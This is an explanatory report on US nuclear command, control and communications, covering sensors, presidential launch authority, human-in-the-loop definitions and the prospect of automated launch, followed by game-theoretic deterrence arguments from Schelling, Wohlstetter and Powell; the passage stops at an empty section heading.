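# Automating Nuclear Command and Control: First Strikes, Retaliation and the Launch Decision

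## How nuclear command and control works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, procedures and communication links through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, and sends any order to the forces that hold them. In the United States, it runs from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, through command centres and an emergency conference with the president, to the crews of missile fields, submarines and bombers. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s.

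The purpose of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is deterrence, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable retaliation. A *first strike* is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons, usually to destroy its ability to hit back. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it could absorb such an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. This requires more than warheads, because a submarine that never receives an order does not retaliate. An attacker may therefore prefer to target the leadership and communication links rather than most of the missiles, a strategy known as *decapitation*. This threat is why American officials describe NC3 as the "fourth leg" of the nuclear triad, alongside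 land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers.

### Always and never

The system must meet two demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever has happened to the network, and no weapon may ever fire or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Officers call measures that serve the first demand positive control and those that serve the second negative control. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) sort the known measures into these two groups in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy's think tank. The negative controls include the two-person rule, electronic locks that open only to a code (permissive action links), and keeping warheads apart from their missiles. The positive controls include hardened radios, mobile command posts, bombers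 on airborne alert, and predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use the weapons. Their table also lists a fully automated launch system as a positive control, since it is meant to ensure that a launch can always be carried out.

The two demands conflict because a step that helps meet one usually makes the other harder to meet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer with a valid order fails to act on it 1 time in 100, and that an officer without one fires anyway 1 time in 1,000. If the rules require two officers to act together, the chance of an unauthorised launch drops from one in a thousand to one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), but the chance that a valid order is not carried out rises from 1 in 100 to almost 2 in 100 (1 − 0.99²). If either officer may fire alone, a valid order fails only 1 time in 10,000, but the risk of an unauthorised launch almost doubles.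 The same trade-off applies to sensors, since requiring two of them to agree reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real attack.

A partial solution is to require agreement within each crew and to have several crews. If either of two separate pairs of officers can launch, then under the invented figures an order fails about once in 2,500 times and an unauthorised launch happens twice in a million. Both rates are lower than for a single officer. Much of the American system works this way, with strict consent required within each link and several links operating in parallel. But these calculations assume that failures are independent. Two officers who believe the same false report, or two sensors that feed the same faulty program, provide far less protection than the calculated rates suggest.

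The other drawback is complexity. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the architecture consists of "what some estimate as 250" ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services. Saltini and colleagues give "more than 200" and Cortino and Murphy "over 250", but both cite earlier editions of the same primer. All three figures therefore rest on one estimate by unnamed people, which is good enough to show the order of magnitude.

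The US nuclear command and control system was built in stages. In the mid-1950s the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, to spot Soviet bombers. SAGE, one of the first computer networks, carried warnings to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1957 the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile, which those radars could not detect, so the Air Force finished a second radar system in 1961 and added infrared satellites in the 1970s. The last large overhaul came in the 1980s. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with them in 27 months. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." The communication pathways were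 fifty years old, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and replacing them between 2025 and 2034.

### One order, from sensor to weapon

Warning of a missile attack starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust from high orbits within minutes of liftoff. Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight. The Space Force operates the satellites and the main warning radars. Planners call the use of each kind of sensor to check the other *dual phenomenology*, because the two independent sources observe the same event using different physics, here infrared light and radar echoes.

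Public sources leave it a little unclear how strictly the American system requires a second source to confirm a threat. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, has softer wording, in which two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. The handbook therefore supports the claim that a second source improves an alert, but not the claim that the system blocks an alert without one.

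The sensor data go into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. The handbook divides its work into four steps. Surveillance is the detection itself. In correlation, staff and software combine the tracks with intelligence on other hostile events. In warning, automated displays show what the sensors have found, and officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the data are sound. In assessment, a commander decides whether to believe the sensor information and judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, does this for North America, and the commander of STRATCOM does it for missile warnings elsewhere.

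The assessment then goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. They hear whether an attack is occurring and what the options are. The conference may be very short, because intercontinental missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive and submarine-launched ones perhaps half that.

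The president alone then decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority states that the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. In principle, an officer may refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written that the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority", but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The United States has never promised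 not to use nuclear weapons first, and the president could order their first use on the same authority.

The legal basis for the president's sole authority is less settled than the practice. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* calls it largely a policy tradition. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948, leaving the chief executive to make the decision "when he considers such decision to be required". If sole authority is a policy, a later policy could require the president to share the decision. Some members of Congress have tried to move toward this by statute, for instance with the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025.

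The president gives the order using the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close at all times and that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks one of these or, if time allows, asks STRATCOM to draw up another. The president then reads officers at the Pentagon a set of unique codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The codes prove only the president's identity. The two-person rule, which binds everyone who handles the weapons further down the chain of command, does not apply to the president's decision. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the arrangement was "designed for speed and decisiveness".

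Staff at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, or at STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska, then send the order as an emergency action message, an encrypted text that tells the forces what to do and lets them verify where it came from. The message travels simultaneously by land lines and undersea cables, hardened communications satellites, and aircraft. Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. The Navy uses about ten fixed stations that broadcast to them continuously at very low frequency. These signals penetrate some way below the surface, so a submarine can receive them without coming up. The broadcast is one-way, so the sender gets no acknowledgement by that route.

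Each of these links has a backup. If the ground command centres are lost, control can pass to the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 with room for the president and the secretary of defense. According to the Pentagon's handbook, one E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes, from randomly chosen bases. Cortino and Murphy write that one is always in the air, but the handbook is the more direct source. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, serves as a backup for STRATCOM's operations centre and relays orders to submarines, missile crews and bombers in a mission called TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". It can also launch the Minuteman III missiles in their silos if the underground control centres are out of action. In 1961 the United States also developed a missile that carried a transmitter instead of a warhead, to broadcast launch codes when the leadership could not.

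Three backups depend on a single aging fleet, the E-6B, which was delivered from 1989 onwards. The Navy is extending its service life to 2038, and its successor, the E-130J, will take over only the relay mission. In December 2025, the Air Force began asking companies about a replacement for the other missions. Congress has withheld some Air Force funding until it receives a plan for the airborne command post.

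At the end of the chain, a crew has a limited time to receive the message, decode it, check that it is valid, authenticate it against the crew's own codes, unlock the weapon if a permissive action link requires it, and commit the weapon. Hayes obtained the STRATCOM instruction that governs how the services test these steps, issued in June 2020 and released in part under the Freedom of Information Act. It requires the services to estimate the reliability of the human part of the chain every year. This measure, "command and control procedures reliability", is the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The instruction also sets grades for the communication links. For the radio connection between the airborne launch system and the missile fields, 99% connectivity over twelve months is green and anything under 96% is red.

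Hayes noticed that the figure for crews and messages then drops out of the calculation that matters most to war planners. They rate an option by its damage expectancy, the chance of doing the desired damage to a target:

$$DE = PLS \times WSR \times PTP \times (1 - P_{clip}) \times PD$$

Here PLS is the probability that the weapon survives an enemy strike before launch, WSR that it works, and PTP that it gets through the defences; P_clip is the probability that it hits terrain on the way, and PD the probability that it does sufficient damage once it arrives. The formula has no term for whether the order got through. With invented numbers, a plan that scores 0.80 on this formula would have a 0.72 chance of success if messages reached crews and crews acted on them nine times in ten. An attacker would have most reason to hit this part of the system, and after a first strike on the communication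 links the missing factor could be far lower. Hayes argues that the omission may give commanders, above all the president, false confidence that nuclear operations will go as planned, and so make them readier to use the weapons. The omission is evident from the text of the instruction, but the greater readiness to use the weapons is his conjecture.

### What already runs by itself

Machines are already part of this chain. The table draws mainly on Saltini and colleagues, and the human roles come from the Pentagon's handbook and Hayes.

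| Step | What runs automatically | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signal processing picks out heat signatures and ballistic tracks; an alert goes out when the data pass preset thresholds | Officers confirm with the sensor sites by voice |
| Assessment | Software merges the feeds and computes trajectories, points of impact and time to target | The commander of NORAD judges whether the attack is real |
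| Advice | Programs set out options and their consequences; readiness reports from the forces update without anyone asking | Military and civilian advisers brief the president |
| Decision | Nothing | The president decides |
| Message | Pre-programmed software composes the authenticated order | Officers verify the president's identity and send the order |
| Execution | Networks route the message to the weapon platforms | Crews decode, authenticate, unlock and commit the weapon |

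The steps before and after the launch decision are heavily automated, and the decision itself is the only step with no automation. Software still influences what the president decides. By the time the conference begins, it has selected which signals count as an event, worked out where the missiles are heading and arranged the possible replies. People check its work at least twice, in the voice call to the sensor site and in the NORAD commander's assessment. The value of these checks depends on how much time and independent information those people have.

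Most of what the table describes can run on *fixed rules*. An engineer writes down a condition, such as a thermal signature above a certain level or a track of a certain shape, and the program reports whenever the condition holds. Another engineer can read the rule, work out in advance what it will do with any given input, and trace an error to the line that caused it. But the rule may fail in cases its author did not foresee. In *machine learning*, engineers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit them. The resulting rule can pick up patterns too faint or complex for anyone to specify, which is why Saltini and colleagues expect it to be useful for telling real launches from harmless events and warheads from decoys. But no one can simply read the rule from those numbers, and its quality depends on the examples. Test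 launches and simulations can supply some, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack because none has ever taken place. Hayes adds that the 2020 testing instruction has no measures for the reliability of AI algorithms, and that whatever the Pentagon now uses in its place is not public.

How a program reaches its output is a separate question from what that output can set off. A learned model that ranks radar tracks for an analyst cannot launch anything. An automated launch system, meaning one that can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision once someone has switched it on, could run on a few fixed rules instead of machine learning. Saltini and colleagues list "fail-deadly" components in their glossary, which treat a loss of communications as evidence of attack and may then trigger automatic responses. A timer and a radio receiver could do this. The worry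 about automated launch is therefore older than modern AI, and banning learned models from the network would not remove it.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually discuss the second question in terms of a loop. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself, but a person can step in to stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

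The Pentagon drew similar lines for weapons in general in its November 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon*, 2012). Such a system has the human out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, because an operator chooses the targets. If it is carried on an unmanned platform and loses its link to the operator, it must not start choosing targets itself. "Human-supervised" weapons, with a human on the loop, come between the two. The directive allowed these to select and engage targets for the close defence of manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, but never to target people.

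The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban weapons that act alone, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve any system outside the approved categories, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some American officers misunderstand this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that existing policy required him to have a human within the decision cycle, and says he "is simply wrong". The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023.

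In a nuclear launch system with a human "on the loop", a machine prepares to retaliate and a person can veto the launch. The veto works only if that person is alive and has a working communication line and enough time to use it. A decapitation strike that kills the person or cuts the line leaves the human out of the loop, and this is the same situation for which a state would want automatic retaliation.

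The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise because the chain from sensor to weapon contains several loops. A person could be in only the last one, pressing a button in response to a warning that no human has examined. American policy seems to account for this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers warning as well as launch. This wording does not specify how much human examination is enough on the warning side, where so much is already automated.

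### What is known of other states

Almost everything above concerns the United States because it publishes the most. But its performance figures are secret. STRATCOM blacked out the numerical test thresholds in the instruction that Hayes obtained. It also withheld some unclassified passages, arguing that together they would reveal classified relationships. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred the functions of some subsystems from open literature.

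Their primer only sketches the systems of the other nuclear powers. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War that links hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. China's is much simpler and has less old hardware to work around, so it can adopt new technology faster. India has a two-tier command authority, with a political council under the prime minister and an executive council to support it. Pakistan's prime minister also heads its command authority, but a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, runs nuclear matters in practice. India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs near the political centre and have less infrastructure, so one well-placed strike could do more harm than it would in a larger network. A 2019 paper by John Harvey lists the functions of the American system, from detecting and characterising an attack to keeping control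 of the forces that survive it. Outsiders can assume that Russia, China, India and Pakistan need the same functions, but finding out which of them machines perform there, and under what rules, is mostly a job for intelligence services.

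## Why deterrence depends on belief in retaliation

A government considering a first strike has to guess how much of its rival's command system would still work afterwards. It has roughly the same incomplete information as everyone else, plus whatever its spies can find. Deterrence depends on this guess, so a fully working retaliatory force will not deter an attacker who believes it would fail. A force that could not retaliate will still deter as long as its weakness stays secret.

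### How much belief is enough

Suppose that an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if the victim does, and that staying at peace is worth zero. Call the attacker's own estimate of the chance of retaliation r. On average the attack then yields (1 − r)G − rL. This is negative, and the attack a bad bet, when

$$r > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the loss from retaliation is 990. The threshold is then 10/1,000, or 1%, so even an attacker who is 98% sure of escaping retaliation should not attack. The economist Thomas Schelling derived the same threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). He set the gain at 1 and the loss at X, which gives 1/(1 + X).

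Such a low threshold suggests that a little doubt about retaliation does no harm, as many people believed in the 1950s. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Even then, he wrote, aggression would be "a folly that would appeal only to an insane adventurer". *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that opposes this view, called it "minimum deterrence", the idea that a Soviet lead in the arms race would not matter as long as the United States could still destroy Soviet cities.

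The article shares its title with the best-known attack on such optimism, which Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, wrote at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Wohlstetter objected that peace is not always worth zero to the attacker. Deterrence, he wrote, "is a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders might one day face disastrous defeat in a war on their periphery, a revolt in the satellite states that could spread to Russia, or what they took to be an American attack in preparation. If holding back would cost them C, the condition becomes

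$$r > \frac{G+C}{G+L}$$

With C at 190, the belief in retaliation needed to deter an attack rises from 1% to 20%, and with C at 490 it rises to 50%. Once C reaches L, the attacker has no reason to wait even if retaliation is certain.

L might also be smaller than people assumed. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and Wohlstetter thought it plausible that in some circumstances its leaders would expect to lose considerably fewer. By his figures, five half-megaton weapons would kill half the population of an unprotected city of 900,000, but it would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters. If L is 90 instead of 990, the basic threshold is 10%.

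Schelling used burglars to give a further reason why small doubts about retaliation matter. If the same chance of prison is enough to deter every burglar who steals for money, raising it further deters no one else. If the chance needed varies among burglars along a bell curve, each increase deters a few more. A state does not know in advance which kind of adversary it will face, so if adversaries vary in the same way, every bit of doubt about retaliation makes it somewhat less safe.

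Both camps might accept that doubt about retaliation does little harm in quiet times, when a rival loses little by waiting, but becomes dangerous in a crisis in which the rival expects to lose a great deal even if it does not attack.

 Forces and command posts take years to build, so a state cannot wait for the crisis before making its threat more certain.

### Weapons, command and will

For a victim to retaliate, enough of its weapons must survive the attack, the command system must survive well enough to carry an order, and someone must be willing to give that order. Call the chances of these s, c and w, each one assuming that the conditions before it hold. Then

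$$r = s \times c \times w$$

With invented values of 0.9 for the weapons, 0.5 for the command system and 0.2 for the will to strike, r is 0.09. That is well above the 1% threshold but too low to deter an attacker whose threshold is 20%. Because the factors multiply, r cannot exceed the smallest of them. Making the weapons invulnerable would raise r only to 0.10, while doubling the 0.2 chance that someone gives the order would raise it to 0.18.

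Wohlstetter's own list was longer, with six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, have the fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Fuel, defences and shelters affect L in the inequality, the damage the attacker expects. The decision to retaliate covers both c and w, the two factors that Hayes found missing from the American formula for damage expectancy.

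| Remedy | Factor it raises | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened silos | Weapons | Costly, and accurate missiles can still destroy them |
| Submarines and mobile missiles | Weapons | Orders are harder to deliver |
| Airborne command posts and spare radio links | Command | More equipment to maintain and protect |
| Launch on warning | Weapons and command | A false alarm could start a war |
| Predelegation and standing orders | Command, and perhaps will | Greater risk of unauthorised use |
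| Limited nuclear options | Will | The attacker has less to fear |
| Automated launch system | Command and will | Nobody can catch an error before launch |

Rovere's ten bombers show how low s can go. Wohlstetter assumed they had ten separate bases and shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, yet he still put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. Even if that figure applies to each bomber separately, r could not exceed about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times below the 1% threshold. Any bombers that happened to be flying would have to get past an alert air defence.

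Buying more bombers was a poor answer because one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might eliminate a squadron and its tankers, which cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. According to congressional hearings in 1956, the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many commentators overrated the force, believing that a third of the bombers were in the air at all times.

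Wohlstetter wanted a mixture of protective measures, and he admitted that alertness, dispersal and mobility all raised the risk of an accidental war. The Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure reduced this problem for bombers. They took off on an uncertain warning to avoid being caught on the ground, then turned back unless they received an order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would therefore come home, whereas if crews flew on unless recalled, one broken radio could start a war. Missiles cannot be launched provisionally in this way, because nobody can reliably call them back.

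An attacker may be able to lower c with a cyber attack alone. *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* models cyber attacks on nuclear command systems as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve first. In the model, conflict is more likely when both sides have advanced cyber capabilities. When only one side has them and both know it, the stronger side stands firm and the situation is more stable. In practice, a state would want to hide such a capability, since the victim could repair a weakness it knew about. The attacker's estimate of r would then be far lower than the victim supposed, so the victim would see no need to correct it.

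### The victim's last move

Suppose s and c are both 1, so every weapon survives and every order gets through. The victim has lost its largest cities and must choose whether to retaliate. In this invented example, its payoff is −500 if it holds fire and −600 if it retaliates, because the attacker has kept some missiles and would fire again in response.

Game theorists solve such a problem by starting from the last move, a method called backward induction. At that move, holding fire (−500) is better for the victim than retaliating (−600), so a victim that cares only about these outcomes holds fire. Retaliation was useful to it only as a threat, and the threat has already failed. The attacker works this out beforehand, sets w at zero, and attacks, however many of the victim's submarines would survive. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) defines credibility by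 whether the threatener would have an incentive to follow through.

Retaliation can sometimes still protect the victim. Wohlstetter described a counterattack on the enemy's remaining bombers and tankers, which might disrupt a second wave and save many lives. This gives even a purely calculating victim a reason to fire, though at airfields rather than cities. But he expected it to work mainly against a badly coordinated attack, such as one that began by accident.

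The attacker also has to be very sure that the victim will reason this way. If the victim has a one in fifty chance of striking back regardless, w is 0.02, twice the 1% threshold. This may be why the paradox troubles theorists more than it has tempted governments to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, accept that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's homeland. But a 2% chance of retaliation would not deter an attacker whose threshold is 20%, so strategists have looked for ways to raise w.

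Forces that can survive a first strike, Wohlstetter's main concern, do little to make retaliation more believable. A victim with a thousand missiles left has the same reason to hold fire as a victim with ten. Such forces do give the victim time, since it does not have to fire before the attacker's missiles land.

Standing orders pass the last move to an officer who has trained for years to carry them out and may do so without comparing −500 with −600. But a leader who is still alive can cancel the orders, and an officer left alone with them may start to make the comparison the leader would. Standing orders therefore help most when the leader is dead, which is a failure of c.

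Anger changes the payoffs. If the victim values revenge at more than 100, retaliating becomes the better last move and the paradox disappears. An attacker can hardly rule this out in a leader whose family has just died. But the leader cannot prove in peacetime that they would want revenge that much, because a calm person's promise to be furious later sounds the same whether or not it is true.

Limited options make retaliation less dangerous for the victim. A victim that can destroy one base, with some hope of a similarly small reply, has more reason to act than one whose only plan is to destroy a country. Colby, in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, complains that the late Cold War American force was built so single-mindedly for massive retaliation that planners neglected smaller uses. But limited options also reduce L, the attacker's loss from retaliation. If that loss is 30 instead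 of 990, the threshold rises from 1% to 25%.

A nuclear war also might not stay limited. Many Cold War leaders on both sides concluded that any use of the smaller weapons risked a catastrophic exchange, as the Heritage Foundation (2025) acknowledges. Wohlstetter doubted there was any stable stopping point between conventional and all-out war. He expected limited nuclear war to move fast and to require local commanders to have authority over the weapons. The fear that a small strike will escalate adds to L, but it also makes the victim more reluctant to order one.

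### Leaving something to chance

Schelling argued that a nuclear threat can deter even if no leader would choose to carry it out. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, which raises the chance of a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread move. An aggressor who starts a crisis therefore risks nuclear war. The threat is that war *may* follow, with the final decision partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance", and using it to coerce an opponent is known as brinkmanship.

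His example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver cannot credibly threaten to kill them both, but he can press the accelerator to the floor, making a fatal crash more likely with every second the hitchhiker keeps the gun.

Schelling also worked out how large the risk should be. Let compliance be worth 1 to the threatener and war cost it Y. Let P be the chance that the threat fails whatever its size, perhaps because the opponent never understood it. If the threatener attaches a probability π of war to defiance, its average payoff is 1 − P − PπY. The threat must be large enough to move the opponent and small enough to be worth making:

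$$\frac{1}{1+X} < \pi < \frac{1-P}{P\,Y}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful threat gains the threatener 1, each side would lose 99 in a war, and the threat fails one time in ten. The threat is useful if defying it carries a chance of war between 1% and about 9%. At 5%, the threat is worth about 0.4 to the threatener. A threat of certain war is worth −9, because whenever it fails, the war happens.

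The range narrows further if the danger begins before the opponent can comply, as it does in the speeding car. Suppose the chance of an accident before then is a fraction *a* of π. Leaving aside P, the upper limit is now 1/(*a*(1 + Y)). This is 5% when *a* is one-fifth, but it falls to 1% when *a* is 1, which equals the lower limit, so no threat is worth making.

Schelling described the American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of all-out war grew as the enemy crossed one after another. Most people thought of the troops as a single trip wire that would either set off all-out war or fail completely. In Schelling's version, if the enemy accepted a one-in-twenty risk of general war and went ahead, both sides would still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it. The enemy's luck would not discredit the threat, just as surviving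 a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

A threat that raises the risk of all-out nuclear war works best against lesser aggression, because after a full first strike the disaster has already happened. The danger must also be real. A leader cannot just announce that the risk has gone from 2% to 7%, but has to do something that makes the conflict harder to control. Schelling's ideal device was a box with a roulette wheel that could start a war on any day. Because nobody could stop it, the machine would commit its owner to the risk.

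But someone still has to choose to run the risk, which raises a version of the credibility problem again. A state that would gain V by prevailing and lose D in a war should stand firm only while the risk of war is below V/(V + D), the same fraction as in the deterrence inequality. Theorists call this threshold the state's critical risk, and a state with a higher critical risk has more *resolve*. The political scientist Robert Powell gave these ideas a game-theoretic basis in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (online 2014).

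*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models two states that bargain in turn, each uncertain of the other's resolve. In this model, the state with greater resolve may not prevail, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. This is partly because each side acts on its estimate of the other, so a determined state that overestimates its opponent's resolve may give way first.

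Standard models of brinkmanship also left out military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off in which a state that uses more force is more likely to win locally but runs a higher risk of nuclear war. In this model, the challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* builds on this work with a model in which states may fight a conventional war over an asset, knowing that it could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

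### Protecting allies

A promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally is harder to believe than a promise to avenge oneself, because the protector's own cities are still intact and retaliating would put them all at risk. French President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Wohlstetter noted the same doubt in 1958. The United States had threatened massive retaliation even for minor aggression, but once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, Europeans began to question whether it would make the sacrifice.

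One response was to station American Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe and share control of them with the host countries. This was meant to raise w, since a government is more likely to avenge its own capital than another country's. Wohlstetter's criticism was mostly about s. The Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with better accuracy and less warning, and missiles that would not survive an attack could not deter it. Joint control also worked against w, because two governments would have to agree, on ambiguous evidence, to launch missiles they could not recall.

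Schelling's account of American troops in Europe avoids some of this. The troops could deter a Soviet leader who was unsure that a war involving American soldiers would stay small, even if an American president would not prefer nuclear war to the loss of Paris. Wohlstetter wanted stronger conventional forces, so that the alliance could meet a limited attack without a nuclear threat.

### Coercion

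A nuclear threat can deter an opponent from starting something, or it can make an opponent act or stop acting, which Schelling called compellence. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture text from the University of California, San Diego, compares a deterrent threat to a trip wire that the defender sets up and leaves, with no time limit. To compel, the threatener usually has to start the danger and keep it going until the other side gives in. Schelling's illustration was a 1% risk of disaster for each week of defiance, which compounds to almost 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. The threatener runs the same risk. Giving in to a compellent threat is also more visible, and so more humiliating, than not attacking.

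Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear coercion works. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2017 that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, the two used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that the weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent invites devastating retaliation. It would still have severe political and economic consequences if the opponent had no nuclear weapons, including those of breaking the nuclear taboo. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none. In the terms of the split, s and c may be close to 1 in such cases, but the threat fails because w is low.

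Matthew Kroenig argued in 2018 that nuclear coercion can succeed, that leaders can rationally raise the risk of nuclear war without wanting one, and that the state with the stronger arsenal has an advantage. The critical-risk formula suggests why a stronger arsenal might help. If the prize is worth 10 and superiority cuts a state's expected loss from 990 to 490, the risk it can rationally run doubles from 1% to 2%. This gives it an edge over an opponent stuck at 1%, but the edge depends on both leaders perceiving very small probabilities accurately. Powell's results also give a reason to doubt that the edge always decides the outcome.

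The historical record cannot fully settle the matter. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the difficulties: deciding which cases to count, judging what would have happened otherwise, and accounting for selection effects. A threat that everyone believes may prevent a crisis and so never enter the data, which leaves doubted threats overrepresented in the recorded crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann could have missed some successes for this reason. However, the problem affects deterrence more than compellence, because there is usually a record when a state demands a change and gets it.

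Nuclear-armed states can also coerce each other with conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that such threats can succeed if, among other things, the challenger has a conventional option that would achieve its military aim without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Such a threat is easier to believe because the state making it could expect to survive carrying it out.

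## The incentive to strike first

A state that wants nothing from a war may still start one if its leaders believe that a rival is about to attack and that whichever side goes first will suffer less. The rival may also want nothing from a war and be reasoning in the same way.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and coming face to face with a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fire in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked whether a small risk of attack on each side can grow in this way until it causes a war.

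His answer for two players who calculate was no, or at least not gradually. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and both sides know these chances. If each chance is 20%, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack 0.4. Both therefore wait, and because each can work out that the other will wait, the risk each faces from the other stays at 20%. If each chance is 80%, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Mutual fear adds nothing to the risk until the chances reach 50%, above which war is certain.

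One unreliable government is enough to cause this. If one side's chance is 80% and the other's is 20%, the reliable side attacks in self-defence. The unreliable side foresees this, so it attacks too.

Fear compounds gradually if the players act out of fear. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more frightened, and so on. Schelling showed that a government with an imperfect warning system can behave like this even if all its officials stay calm. When the danger of attack rises, it is rational to act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives the rival reason to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the other side's chance. Both settle at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths, they settle at 10%, and if each adds the whole, the risk keeps rising.

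Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react less readily, but inspectors could not verify such an agreement because they cannot observe how long officers wait to be sure an attack is real.

### A threshold for striking

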